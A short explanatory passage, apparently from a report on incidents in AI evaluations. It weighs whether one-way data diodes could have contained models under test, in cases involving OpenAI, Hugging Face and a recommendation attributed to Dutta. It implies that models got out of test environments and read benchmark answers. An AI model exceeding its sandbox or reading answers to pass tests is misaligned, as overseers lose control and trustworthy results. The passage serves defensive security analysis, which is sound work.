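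It would have worked only if the environment had no other way out. A model under test has to send commands to the test computers and read the results, so that connection must run both ways. The servers running the models would therefore have needed the same isolation as the test computers. Researchers would also have had to read the results on site or send them out through another controlled exit.

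OpenAI could have cut the same route without a diode by disconnecting the environment and bringing in packages on disks. A diode is more convenient if the packages change often. With either method, staff have to choose the packages in advance, so a test slows down when a model needs one nobody expected.

Hugging Face could not have used a diode in the same way. Its customers upload and download files over the internet, so a diode on that connection would have shut the service down. A diode could have carried its security logs to an isolated store, where an intruder could not have deleted them. That would have helped the investigators but would not have kept the models out.

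Dutta also recommends keeping the original of any sensitive data in a protected zone and sending approved copies out through a diode. This protects the original from changes, but the models only needed to read the answers, so the diode would have helped only if someone had left the answers out of the copy.
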